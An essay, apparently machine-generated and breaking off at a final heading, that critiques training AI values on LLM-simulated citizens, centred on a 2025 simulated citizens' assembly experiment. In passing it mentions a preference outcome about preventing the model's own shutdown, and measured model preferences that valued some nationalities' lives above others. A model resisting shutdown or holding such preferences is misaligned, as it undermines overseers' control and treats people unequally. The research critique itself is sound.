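# Training AI Values on Simulated Publics: The Circularity Problem

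## Simulated publics and the circularity question

A simulated public is a set of answers that a language model produces while playing many different people. A developer writes short descriptions of a few hundred or a few thousand citizens, has the model answer the same question as each of them, and counts the answers as a pollster would. Social scientists have tried this as a cheap substitute for surveys. Some AI researchers have used it to decide what values a model should have. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained one model to match the votes of a citizens' assembly in which another model played every member. The objection is that this is circular, because the citizens' answers come from a language model, and that model's political and cultural biases may be mistaken for the will of the public.

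### Where a model's opinions come from

A language model starts out as a text predictor. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), a model gives "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one after the words "Can you come", but changing "come" to "eat" makes "bananas" the likelier word. To generate text, the model picks one of the likely next words, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions fit a large body of human writing. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

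A base model's training text contains many people's sentences about carbon taxes, and the model continues a passage in whatever way those sentences make likely. The balance of opinion in the text should therefore affect the model's output, and it seems to. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compares open-source models with their own training data on eight policy issues and reports a correlation of 0.88 between the stances in the data and the stances in the models' outputs. Eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation doesn't establish the cause, but the result is about what one would expect if models get their political stances from their training data.

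The next stage, alignment training, shapes a model's conduct and expressed values, usually so that it behaves as a helpful assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that text prediction teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. The paper gives evidence for this account, though it may be incomplete. If it is roughly right, a developer who sets up a simulated public is asking a system trained to play one character to play the others again.

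Developers commonly do alignment training in two steps, supervised fine-tuning and then preference optimisation, as *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) notes. In supervised fine-tuning the developer supplies example answers and raises the probability that the model will give them. In preference optimisation the developer supplies two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, use a version that scores an answer y to a prompt x by the average log-probability the model M gives to each word or word-piece in it:

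r(x, y) = (β / |y|) · log M(y | x)

Here |y| is the length of the answer and β is a scaling constant. Training then pushes up the quantity

p(winner beats loser) = σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) − γ )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and γ is a margin by which the winner should lead. After enough pairs, the model tends to write answers like the winners.

These formulas have no term for who expressed the preferences, so they treat labels from a thousand citizens, ten contractors or another language model identically. This is why Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *PERSONA*, hold that training on human feedback instils the opinions of whoever gave the feedback. After training, the model has its own stance, meaning the answer it gives to a value question when the prompt doesn't ask it to play anyone.

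### Personas and silicon sampling

A persona is the description of a person that the developer puts in the prompt. Suppose the persona is a 58-year-old married woman in Ohio, a Republican who drives a school bus and has a household income of $61,000. The developer asks whether she would prefer a world in which the United States introduces a national carbon tax (A) or one in which it does not (B), and instructs the model to reply with one letter. The model returns B. The developer then swaps in a 29-year-old woman, a Democrat who teaches in Oregon, and the model returns A. Both women are fictional, and each letter is a prediction of how someone like her would answer.

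Silicon sampling, the use of such personas in place of survey respondents, goes back to Argyle and colleagues. They turned the details of thousands of real participants in large American surveys into first-person backstories, with lines such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican." They then had OpenAI's GPT-3 complete sentences like "In 2016, I voted for". Argyle and colleagues argued that a model contains many biases, one for each sort of person whose writing it was trained on, rather than the single bias people usually talk about, and that the right description can select among them. They used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how closely a model's patterns of attitude match those of real groups.

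They also had to deal with the fact that people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of voters. Write V for a vote and B for a backstory. A model without personas mixes backstories in whatever proportions its training text happened to have. Silicon sampling replaces those proportions with the ones in a representative survey:

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P_survey(B), summed over all backstories B

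The second factor is now as accurate as the survey. The first factor, the model's estimate of how a person with that backstory votes, is unchanged. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that the method works as long as this estimate is accurate.

The circularity objection is mostly about that first factor. If a model makes simulated rural Republicans a little too fond of carbon taxes, another thousand of them will share the error, so a bigger sample won't average it out. Pollsters are used to sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows, so a simulated poll of 10,000 can look much more trustworthy than it is.

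The method has changed little since. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes the standard version, in which researchers prompt the model with a set of personas, treat each call as one draw from the answers such a person might give, and add up the results. The models themselves have changed more. GPT-3 was close to a plain text predictor, but by 2024, according to Castricato and colleagues, every strong openly available model had already been trained substantially on preferences. Today's simulated citizens therefore usually come from a model that already leans toward certain views, which is one reason later comparisons with real surveys have been more cautious than the first.

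### What a citizens' assembly does

An opinion poll adds up people's separate answers, while the members of a citizens' assembly work together. *Bringing public judgement to democracy* (2021), a draft OECD guide for politicians and officials, describes an assembly as a small, broadly representative group that weighs evidence, looks for common ground and writes detailed recommendations for a public authority.

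A two-stage lottery selects the members. According to DemNext's *Before the Assembly*, a guide for organisers, organisers often begin by sending 10,000 to 30,000 invitations at random. A second draw, among the people who accept, balances the group by gender, age, location and a measure of socioeconomic position. Experts with differing views prepare an information kit and a list of speakers. The members then spend at least four full days, often over several months, learning about the issue and discussing it in small groups and as a whole group, with trained facilitators. They aim for a proposal that a large share of them can strongly support, and vote only if they cannot find one. The authority that calls the assembly should promise beforehand to respond to its recommendations.

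A good poll also selects people at random, but it records the opinions they hold when the interviewer calls. The OECD contrasts "collective public judgements" with people's "top-of-mind opinions". Someone might arrive at an assembly opposed to a carbon tax, learn that households would get the revenue back, and leave in favour. Someone else might hear about the effect on truck drivers and turn against it. The assembly's recommendations are based on the views these two left with, not the ones a poll would have recorded beforehand.

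*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a simulation to stand in for an assembly. The personas should reproduce how opinions are distributed across demographic groups in the real population, and they should respond to one another, so that the exchange shapes what they conclude. A pipeline that asks each persona once, alone, can meet only the first condition, which makes it a simulated poll.

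### The loop

The circularity objection is about a sequence of steps:

simulator → simulated answers → target values → trained model → next simulator

The simulator is the language model that plays the citizens, answering every question once for each persona. The developer turns the answers into target values, the preferences that training will try to instil. For example, if 62 of 100 personas choose the carbon tax, the target might be a 62% probability of choosing it. The trained model is the model whose values the developer then changes to match the targets. It can be the simulator itself, a smaller related model or a successor. If the developer later uses the trained model to play a new set of citizens, the process becomes a loop, and each full cycle counts as one generation.

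Yin and colleagues ran nearly the whole loop inside a single model. The model received a persona description, wrote a question such a person might ask, wrote two answers, judged which was better, and then trained on about 60,000 of its own verdicts. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark with a language model as judge, one small Google model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 51.1% to 69.2%, after a correction for answer length. The experiment concerned helpfulness in chat and did not involve politics. Still, it shows that a loop with no human answers in it can improve a model by the measure its builders cared about.

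Simulated publics are attractive partly because they are cheap. DemNext estimates that an assembly costs from $26,000, for a small local one in Brazil, to several million euros, for a large national one in France. Argyle and colleagues paid $75 for 15,626 simulated voters, or about half a cent each. Simulations are also faster, since they can finish the same day, while an assembly typically needs two months for design and political commitment and up to two more for the lottery before deliberation begins. Researchers are still trying to speed simulations up. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares a fast and a slow method on OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and finds the fast one at least as good, although both diverge meaningfully from the human samples. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) notes that companies already sell synthetic personas for testing products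 and services.

Developers have another reason to simulate respondents, one that pollsters mostly lack. A new training method produces new answers, and the people who judged last year's answers are no longer available to judge them. Castricato and colleagues built 1,586 personas from US census records partly so that different methods could be tested repeatedly with the same respondents.

Coverage is probably the strongest reason to simulate a public. A developer who wants a model to have sensible preferences over 500 possible events has 124,750 pairs to consider. No survey has asked the public about most of these pairs or ever will, and an assembly can spend four days on a single question.

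### Three claims to test

People who call this process circular may mean any of three things, which an invented example helps to distinguish. Suppose 55% of the real public favours some policy, and a model without a persona chooses it 95% of the time. When the same model plays a representative set of citizens, 70% of its answers support the policy, and training on those answers lowers its support without a persona to 70%. The developer can truthfully report that the model's distance from the public fell from 40 points to 15, but a critic would also be right that the remaining 15 points came from the simulator.

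The first claim, bias inheritance, is that the trained model takes on the simulator's bias. As the example shows, comparing the model before and after training cannot settle this, because a model can improve and still inherit bias. A better test would train one copy of a model on simulated answers and another on real people's answers to the same questions, then compare the two copies' own stances. If the first copy ends up further from the public, in the direction the simulator leans, that is evidence of inheritance. Repeating the test with different simulators would make it stronger. If simulators with opposite leanings produced trained models with the same stances, that would be evidence against the claim.

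The second claim, that the bias grows with each generation, does not follow from the first. A loop that copies a 15-point error exactly is still 15 points off after ten generations. The error grows only if each generation adds to it, for instance because a more biased model also simulates more biased citizens. Testing this requires running the loop for several generations and comparing each one with the same real answers. A widening gap would support the claim, and a gap that levels off or closes would count against it. The spread of opinion needs to be measured separately, because disagreement among the simulated citizens can disappear while the average stays the same. The loop may also behave quite differently if the developer adds fresh human answers along the way.

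The third claim is that the usual checks cannot detect any of this. These checks compare the personas with the census, test the trained model on held-out simulated answers, or ask a language model to judge the results. For the census-based dataset of Castricato and colleagues, for example, GPT-4 answered each question and then rewrote its answer to suit a persona. The dataset records the rewrite as the persona's preferred answer. When GPT-4 played the persona and chose between the two answers, it picked the rewrite 96% of the time. But if GPT-4 was wrong about what such a person values, the same mistake could have shaped both the rewrite and the choice. Castricato and colleagues also had 80 people act out 20 of the personas, and GPT-4's choices agreed substantially with theirs. This check is more independent, although these people were also imitating someone else.

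The circularity claim can be tested by comparing a simulation with held-out data, meaning real answers that the developer has kept out of both training and prompt design. The claim gains support if a simulation passes the customary checks but misses the held-out answers by a wide margin, and loses support if those checks reliably detect such errors. Some critics may be making the stronger claim that no check at all could find the error, which a single survey that found it would refute. The harder cases are the thousands of pairs that no survey has covered. The developer has no held-out data for these, which is also why the simulation was attractive, and must either infer its accuracy from questions that do have human answers or survey people.

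## The 2025 experiment that trained a model on a simulated citizens' assembly

*Utility Engineering* mostly measures what language models prefer. Mazeika and colleagues, who mainly work at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, tried to change those preferences only in the last experiment. They wanted to change them because of what they had measured. By their calculation, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones, and most of the models they tested clustered together politically, which they link to earlier reports of a left-leaning bias. A developer who wants to remove preferences like these has to replace them with others. Mazeika and colleagues proposed using the preferences of a citizens' assembly, and simulated an assembly to get them.

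### Choosing between outcomes

The measurements start from forced choices. The prompt describes two outcomes, asks which implied state of the world the respondent would prefer, and accepts only "A" or "B" as a reply. The outcomes are a mixed lot: the examples include receiving a kayak, a national carbon tax, a 2% rise in interest rates and an asteroid that devastates the Earth. From many such choices, Mazeika and colleagues estimate a utility for each outcome, a number for how much the model favours it. More exactly, each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the chance that the model picks x over y is

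P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. If the averages are 1 apart and both spreads are 1, the model should pick the better outcome about 76% of the time. A ranking of this kind predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices on pairs left out of the fitting, against 50.3% for random answers, so the choices are at least consistent with one another.

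The experiment used 373 outcomes, which form 69,378 possible pairs, to build 12,746 questions for the assembly. That is exactly twice 6,373, the number of pairs the paper's usual sampling rule (2N log₂ N pairs for N outcomes) gives for 373 outcomes. The questions therefore probably cover 6,373 pairs, each in both orders, because some models tend to pick the same letter regardless of which outcome it labels. Of the questions, 10,196 were for training and the other 2,550 were for testing.

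Many of the example outcomes begin with "You", which causes problems when personas answer. A simulated bus driver who prefers the kayak is choosing for a bus driver, and training then turns that choice into the model's own stance. This hardly matters for kayaks, but it could matter a good deal for another outcome shown in the paper, stopping an attempt to shut "you" down, which a human persona might read as a threat to her life. The paper doesn't list the 373 outcomes, so it is unclear how many are like this.

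The other problem, which Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge for their work in general, is that the prompt sets no common baseline, so each model's answers depend on its own assumptions about the current state of the world. If those assumptions include a cure for cancer, the model may put little value on news of one. Real citizens would disagree about the baseline, for instance about how bad climate change already is, but in a simulated assembly a single model supplies it for everyone.

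### Six personas per question

The simulator was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. For each question, Mazeika and colleagues gave it six personas, and each persona cast one vote. The target value for the question is the vote share:

p̂(o₁ over o₂ | q) = (number of personas who vote for o₁) / K

Here q is the question, o₁ and o₂ are the two outcomes, and K is 6. If four of the six prefer the carbon tax, the target is 4/6, or about 67%. The votes on all the questions total 76,476, which would be expensive to collect from people.

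The personas come from the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey, which supplied each persona's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state. Mazeika and colleagues write that these real profiles make the assembly demographically representative, which is fair for those seven traits. The survey doesn't ask about political party, however, so they assigned each persona a party at random, with equal chances of Democrat and Republican.

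This leaves out independents. It also removes the link between party and everything else about a person, so a retired rancher in Wyoming and a young social worker in Boston are equally likely to be Republicans. It is hard to say how much this distorts the totals. If the simulated answers depend mostly on party, the totals depend mainly on the even split between parties. The draw also makes individual panels uneven. Only about 31% of panels of six would have three members from each party, and one in 32 would come entirely from one party, though this unevenness cancels out over thousands of questions.

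In the NeurIPS version, a diagram of the method labels this stage "Collect Preferences & Reach Consensus", but the appendix describes no process for reaching consensus. It lists two stages, one that creates the citizens and one that collects their votes, and no citizen sees another's vote or can change their own. The appendix also mentions a "Step 3" that isn't on the list, possibly left over from an earlier design. By the conditions that Jang and colleagues set, this is a simulated poll, with a separate panel for every question. Separate votes do have one advantage over a consensus as training targets, because they preserve disagreements such as a four-to-two split.

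### Two sentences about the parties

The prompt contains a profile and instructions for the simulator to reflect the biases, beliefs, accent and word choice that fit that profile. The accent and word choice can't make much difference because the reply is a single letter. The prompt ends with two instructions about party: "When your Political Party is Democrat, do not assume far left ideologies" and "When your Political Party is Republican, do not assume moderate ideologies."

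Both instructions move the assembly to the right, one by moving Democrats toward the centre and the other by moving Republicans away from it. Mazeika and colleagues don't give a reason, but the obvious explanation is that they saw the simulator portray Democrats as too left-wing and Republicans as too moderate, or expected it to. If that is why they added the instructions, they were correcting for the bias that the circularity objection is about.

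A correction may well be better than none, but it is hard to know how large it should be. The paper compares neither the corrected nor the uncorrected votes with a survey of real partisans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of simulated Democrats and 41% of simulated Republicans prefer a world with the carbon tax when the two sentences are left out, and that 90% and 20% do when they are included. The model's reaction to those two sentences would then lower the assembly's support from 68% to 55%, and someone would have to ask real people to learn which total is closer to the truth.

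The sentences may also change the spread of opinion. Some real Republicans are moderates and some real Democrats are far to the left, and a simulator that follows the instructions will leave out both groups.

Because of this correction, the experiment doesn't quite fit the simplest version of the objection, in which the simulated public just reproduces the model's own politics. The target values combine the simulator's portrayal of partisans with the researchers' view of what is wrong with that portrayal. Mazeika and colleagues could easily test the correction's effect by running the same assembly with and without the two sentences and reporting the difference, but they include no such comparison.

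### The training step

The model to be changed was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller relative of the simulator. Mazeika and colleagues trained it with a loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

L_utility = average over questions of [ −p · log P(o₁ | q) − (1 − p) · log P(o₂ | q) ]

Here p is the assembly's vote share for the first outcome, and P is the probability the model gives to the letter that stands for each outcome. For a single question, the loss is smallest when the model's probability for the first outcome equals p. If four of six personas chose the carbon tax and the model gives that option 90%, the loss is about 0.84. At 67% it is about 0.64, its minimum. The aim is therefore for the model to match the panel's split, not to side with the majority every time.

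Training on one-letter answers could damage the model's other abilities, so a second term discourages unnecessary change:

L_LM = average over general texts x of Σ ‖ h(x) − h₀(x) ‖², summed over the model's layers

In this term, h(x) stands for the numbers inside a layer as the model processes a text, and h₀(x) for the corresponding numbers in the original model. The term grows as h(x) moves further from h₀(x) on ordinary text. Training minimises the sum of the two terms over two passes through the data. The final layer, which turns the model's internal state into words, is held fixed.

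On the ethics checklist that NeurIPS requires, Mazeika and colleagues write, "No human subjects were used." The census collected respondents' ages and incomes, but not their views on carbon taxes. The researchers wrote the party instructions and, it appears, the outcomes, and Llama-3.3-70B generated every vote. Even the general texts in the second term come from Magpie-Pro, a dataset made by prompting chat models. The public's actual opinions can reach the trained model only through what Llama's training data contains about them, and only after Meta's alignment training.

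### Agreement with the simulated voters

The small model agreed with the majority of the simulated voters on 73.2% of the 2,550 test questions before training and 90.6% afterwards. That increase of about 440 questions is far too large to be luck, so the training clearly moved the model's answers toward its targets.

In the abstract, Mazeika and colleagues describe the result as generalising to new scenarios. The test questions were new, but most of the outcomes in them had also appeared in training questions. Each outcome appears in about 68 questions, about 55 of which were in the training set. A model that has learned from those roughly where each outcome ranks can answer most test questions by comparing two ranks. The paper doesn't say how the researchers divided the questions. If they did so at random without keeping the two orders of a pair together, some test questions repeat a training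 pair with the options swapped.

A score this high also suggests that the simulated citizens were seldom closely divided. Suppose 60% of a very large pool of personas would choose A. A panel of six drawn from that pool would tie about 28% of the time and produce a majority for B about 18% of the time, and no model could predict when. For a model to reach 90.6%, most panels must have been voting on fairly one-sided questions, as one would expect when the options include disasters such as an asteroid. Real people would presumably answer many of these questions the same way. A simulated public is more likely to go wrong on contested policies, and Mazeika and colleagues don't give a separate score for those.

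The paper doesn't report how often the simulator would agree with the assembly's majority if it answered the same 2,550 questions with no persona in the prompt. That comparison would have helped a great deal. If the two agreed on 90% of the questions, the personas would have added little, and the small model would mostly have learned to imitate a larger related model. If they agreed on only 70%, the personas would have changed a lot. The same figure for other models would also be useful, since Mazeika and colleagues find that larger models tend to share preferences.

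They also checked whether the model still acts on its utilities. They asked it open questions, such as which museum painting it would save from a fire, and counted how often it named the answer with the highest utility. This share, which they call utility maximisation, fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. They describe it as mostly preserved, which seems a little generous, since it fell by about a sixth and wasn't high to begin with (the largest models they tested score above 60%). After training, the model's free-text answers followed its A-or-B choices somewhat less closely. People mostly use these models through free text, and the paper doesn't show whether the trained model's written answers about policy moved toward the assembly's.

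### Noise and shared error

Six voters are too few to give a reliable estimate of opinion on a single question. When opinion is evenly split, the standard error of the vote share is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 6), or about 20 percentage points.

Training doesn't rely on any single question, though. An outcome that appears in 68 questions collects about 410 votes, and the standard error of its overall share is at most √(0.25 / 410), or about 2.5 points. Spreading the votes thinly over many pairs is sensible, and other parts of the design deserve more criticism than the use of only six votes per question.

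Errors that all the personas share behave differently. Suppose the simulator adds 10 points to everyone's chance of preferring the carbon tax. Errors of the two kinds combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

total error = √( shared error² + sampling error² )

With six votes this is √(10² + 20²), or about 22 points. With 410 votes it is about 10.3 points, and with a million it is 10. The simulator's lean could cause such an error here, but so could the party instructions, the even split between the parties and the wording of the question, which also affect every panel.

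The test set can't reveal an error of this kind, because the same simulator produced its labels. If Llama-3.3-70B overrates the carbon tax in the training questions, it should overrate it in the test questions too, and a small model that learns the mistake will score higher. The rise from 73.2% to 90.6% would look the same whether the simulated votes were close to American opinion or 20 points away from it. The figure measures how well the training transfers the votes. It suggests the training would transfer errors in the votes about equally well, but it doesn't measure how large those errors are.

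### The map of politicians

The evidence for reduced political bias comes from a plot of policy preferences. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 150 policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty, and estimated how much each model favours each one. They did the same for more than 30 political figures and party averages. They then used principal component analysis, which reduces long lists of numbers to a few coordinates while keeping as much of the variation as possible. The first coordinate captures 74.0% of the variation and separates left from right. Most of the models sit close together on the plot. The model trained on the assembly has moved out of that cluster, and the researchers describe its bias as visibly reduced but don't quantify the reduction.

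The politicians on the map are simulated too. Llama-3.3-70B answers the forced-choice questions after a prompt that begins with a line such as "You are Joe Biden". So the same model cast the votes, supplied the test labels and generated the politicians' positions that readers use to judge the result. The caption warns that the model's knowledge ends in December 2023 and that those positions may be out of date. A more serious risk is that Llama exaggerates or understates the distance between the parties, which would affect both the assembly and the politicians' positions.

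The simulated politicians do look plausible. The utilities of Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlate at 0.98, and those of Sanders and Donald Trump at only 0.13. But a model's training data includes thousands of pages about what senators and presidents want and nothing about the views of a particular bus driver in Ohio, so simulating Sanders well is weak evidence that the model can simulate her. Politicians also leave voting records, which could easily have provided real landmarks.

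Training moved the small model's answers away from a region that contains most models, apparently including the simulator when it has no persona. This part of the result doesn't depend on the landmarks, and it counts against the crudest form of the circularity objection. If the personas had merely repeated the simulator's own stance, training on their votes should have left the small model in that region.

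It is harder to say that the new position is less biased. The midpoint between the two parties' politicians may not match the public's views, since most people may side with one party on the death penalty and with the other on immigration. The two sentences in the prompt push the assembly to the right, which is the direction a left-leaning model has to move to look more balanced on this map. Some of the improvement may therefore come from those sentences and some from the personas' profiles, and the experiment gives no way to separate the two effects.

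### The case for the experiment

Mazeika and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, and if it is judged as one, much of the criticism above does not apply. They tested whether ordinary fine-tuning can replace a model's preferences with a chosen set, and showed that it can for a small model's answers to forced-choice questions. Any reasonably consistent targets would have been enough to show this, and simulated ones were easy to get. The method would also work unchanged with real votes, since the loss needs only a number between 0 and 1 for each question.

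Their second argument is that a model nobody has corrected still has values, the ones it happened to pick up in training. If it values the lives of one nationality at ten times those of another, training it on even a flawed simulated public might be an improvement.

That is reasonable up to a point, but the paper doesn't show it. The diagram of the method contrasts an exchange rate of five Norwegian lives for one American life with an even one, but the results include no exchange rates for the trained model. They wouldn't necessarily be even, because every persona is an American whom the prompt tells to bring personal biases, and a faithful simulation of such people might well favour Americans. A developer who wants a model to match the public and also to be free of certain biases may have to choose, and an accurate simulation would make that conflict clearer.

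Mazeika and colleagues were more careful in the NeurIPS version of their paper than in the preprint they revised in February 2025, which has no limitations section or impact statement. In the NeurIPS version, they say that language models stand in for human participants in the political and assembly experiments, which they describe as demonstrations "rather than production-ready tools". They add in the impact statement that the assembly approach has "certain demographic and cultural limitations", and they raise the question of who should have the authority to shape an AI's values. These are mostly worries about whom the assembly represents, but a language model would still generate the answers even if the profiles were perfectly representative.

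In the abstract on the conference page, Mazeika and colleagues still write of "aligning utilities with a citizen assembly", without the word "simulated". Someone who read only the abstract could easily think that real citizens had met.

### Other pipelines that train on simulated people

Two projects from the previous section take a similar approach, differing mainly in which model plays the people and who checks the result. In the dataset of Castricato and colleagues, GPT-4 supplies the personas' preferences. If a developer trains a model toward those preferences and then has GPT-4 play the same personas to judge the outcome, the same model sets the targets and judges the result, as in the assembly experiment. Castricato and colleagues did, however, check GPT-4 against human role-players. Yin and colleagues went further and used a single model for every role.

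Mazeika and colleagues used a larger model to teach a smaller one, but they didn't have the smaller model simulate the citizens in a second round, so their results can't show whether a bias grows over generations. They also didn't train a second copy of the smaller model on real people's votes, which would have shown how much bias the first copy had inherited. On a modest scale, they could have put a few hundred of the 12,746 questions to a few hundred real Americans and used the answers as held-out data to test both the simulated votes and the trained model.

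## What the circularity argument establishes

Nobody put the assembly's questions to real Americans, so critics of the experiment have to rely on an argument instead of a measurement. Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. A language model produces the simulated answers, and it has only its training and its prompts to work from.
2. That model has political and cultural biases.
3. The simulated answers therefore contain those biases.
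4. Training moves a model's values toward the simulated answers.
5. The trained model therefore acquires the simulator's biases, and the developer mistakes them for the values of the public.

Mazeika and colleagues' results support the claim about training, at least for A-or-B choices, and they also found that most models lean the same way politically. The inference from a biased model to biased answers is much weaker. It would hold if a model could only express its own stance, but researchers use personas to get other answers from it. Some bias probably gets through anyway, though we can't work out how much by argument.

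The argument also assumes that a simulated public should match the real one. Jang and colleagues point out that one can judge a simulated deliberation descriptively, by how closely it resembles the way people deliberate, or normatively, by whether it is balanced, inclusive and responsive to reasons. A developer who only wanted balanced values could accept a gap between the simulation and the public, but could no longer say that the public had chosen those values, which is the main reason to consult the public.

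### What a simulation can contain

The best case for the objection comes from information theory, which measures how much one thing reveals about another by how far learning the first reduces uncertainty about the second. Suppose A affects B, B affects C, and C has no other connection to A. The data processing inequality states that C cannot contain more information about A than B does. Processing can lose information about A, but it can't create any. For a simulated public this gives

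I(public; simulated answers) ≤ I(public; simulator and prompts)

where I is the amount of information that the second item contains about the first.

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) applies the inequality to models that train on their own output. If no outside information enters the loop, each generation can at best preserve the previous one's information about the world, and will usually lose some. Random sampling makes the answers more varied but adds no information about the world.

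Here is the loss at work, with one invented number. Suppose a simulator picks the side that most of the public favours on 80% of questions. A trained model agrees with the simulator on 90.6% of them, as in the assembly experiment, and its disagreements fall at random. It will then match the public on about 74%. (The small model in that experiment had training data of its own, so it could in principle be right where the simulator was wrong. The ceiling would then have to include whatever the small model already contained.)

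Information in the prompts also counts toward the ceiling. In the assembly experiment, the prompts contained no citizen's opinion on any of the questions, but other designs give the model more information. According to *Necessary for What?* (2026), Pew Research Center built "digital twins" of its survey panelists by giving a model each person's demographic profile and earlier survey answers. The paper cites evaluations in which earlier answers predicted individuals' responses better than demographics did. Such a simulation starts with real evidence about opinion, so its ceiling is correspondingly higher.

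Critics can easily read too much into this inequality. It limits how much information a simulator can contain about the public, but it doesn't specify how high that limit is. A model trained on millions of arguments about carbon taxes may contain a great deal of information about who supports them. The inequality also doesn't measure accuracy. A simulator that overstated support for every policy by exactly 20 points would contain as much information about the public as a perfect poll, since anyone who knew about the error could subtract 20.

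Circularity also does not prevent a trained model from ending up closer to the public than the simulator's own stance was. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) distinguish the information that data contain from the part that a limited procedure can reach, in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. One of their examples is a list with a single 1 hidden among zeros. If the list has eight places, reading all of it gives the position of the 1, which is three bits of information. Someone who can inspect only four places learns two bits on average. Inspecting the rest yields the remaining bit without anything being added to the list. Personas might similarly draw out facts about the public that have no effect on the simulator's answer when the prompt specifies no persona.

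The circularity argument does show that adding personas or rounds of training cannot supply the public's view on a matter about which the model and its prompts contain no evidence. This is a problem for the thousands of comparisons that no survey has covered, though many resemble questions that people have answered or argued about somewhere.

### Having a stance and predicting other people's

A campaign strategist who would never vote for the other party may still predict its voters well, since her job depends on it. The same could be true of a language model, because training on text rewards a base model for predicting what a rancher or a union organiser writes next, not for agreeing with either of them.

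A model's own stance can still interfere with its predictions. One form of this is what psychologists call the false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their choices. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, tested for it in four models of that time, using stories from a 1977 psychology experiment. In one story, a class votes on whether to write term papers individually or in groups of three. The prompt told the model that it was a particular student who had chosen one of the options, then asked what percentage of the general public would agree.

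Claude 3 Opus estimated public support for individual papers at 60% when the prompt assigned it that choice and at 40% when the prompt assigned it group papers. Llama 2's estimates were 60.3% and 49.0%, and GPT-4's were 60.0% and 59.7%. This effect, a higher estimate of support for a choice when the model is assigned it, appeared in three of the four stories for each of the four models, usually less strongly than in people.

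Choi and colleagues assigned the choices because the models' free choices were too uniform to compare. GPT-4, for instance, chose individual papers for all 40 of the students it played. Their main experiment therefore measures the effect of a choice written into the prompt, which may differ from the effect of a stance acquired in training. The models are also old, and results about term papers may not carry over to questions like carbon taxes. I conclude only that a model's predictions about other people can shift toward a choice it has been given, and that the size of the shift varies a lot between models and questions.

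### Why agreement is not evidence of accuracy

A developer who tests a trained model on more simulated answers is checking a source against itself. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston 1986) describes the same difficulty with the senses. Suppose someone believes that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. Another person can check by looking or by studying a photograph, but both methods rely on sight. A track-record argument for trusting the senses lists many beliefs confirmed in this way. Alston calls the argument epistemically circular because nobody could establish its premises without already relying on the senses. It is not circular in the ordinary logical sense, since its conclusion isn't one of its premises.

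According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston held that such arguments can still justify their conclusion, provided that the source really is reliable. But a believer in crystal balls can offer the same defence, so such arguments don't help anyone decide what to trust.

The encyclopedia also gives an example, from Jonathan Vogel, that is closer to the simulated assembly. Roxanne has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works. She sees the gauge read "full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, without ever looking in the tank. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Stewart Cohen argued that it is a problem for any theory on which people can gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable.

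Titelbaum argues in *Tell Me You Love Me* that an investigation can support a conclusion only if it could also have undermined it. Roxanne's procedure could never have counted against the gauge, so it can't count in the gauge's favor. Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation.

In the assembly experiment, agreement with the simulated majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on the test. The rise is evidence that the training worked, because agreement could have stayed at 73.2%, which would have shown that the training had failed. But the score is no evidence that the simulated votes resemble public opinion, because no score on that test would have counted against that claim.

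Philosophers disagree about how far the criticism extends. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, argues that the basic mistake is to trust an unverified source on any subject, including its own reliability. On that view, a developer who uses an untested simulator to choose training targets has already made the mistake before running any circular test. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, respond to a different critic. They argue that a blanket ban on this type of circular reasoning is unwarranted and that modest restrictions are enough to block the bad cases.

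Developers don't have to settle the philosophical dispute, because they can check a simulated public by surveying real people, just as Roxanne can check her fuel gauge with a dipstick. The dispute is hard to settle for the senses because every check on them eventually uses them again.

A second language model is a weaker check on the first than it looks. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write survey answers and then score them. Its scoring errors had about a quarter of the variance of those from a method based on text similarity (0.21 against 0.87). When GPT-4o scored Claude's answers instead, the variance was almost as low. Low variance isn't a fault in itself, and the language models matched the intended scores more often than the similarity method did. But changing the judge made little difference, so agreement between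 two models may not be independent confirmation.

Some tests against real data are also too easy to pass. *Necessary for What?* notes that researchers often validate synthetic panels by checking for known differences between groups, and that a model can pass by answering mainly from the demographic label in its prompt. A simulator might correctly show more opposition to a carbon tax among Republicans than among Democrats, yet be badly wrong about the size of the gap or the overall level of opposition.

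### A simple model of the loop

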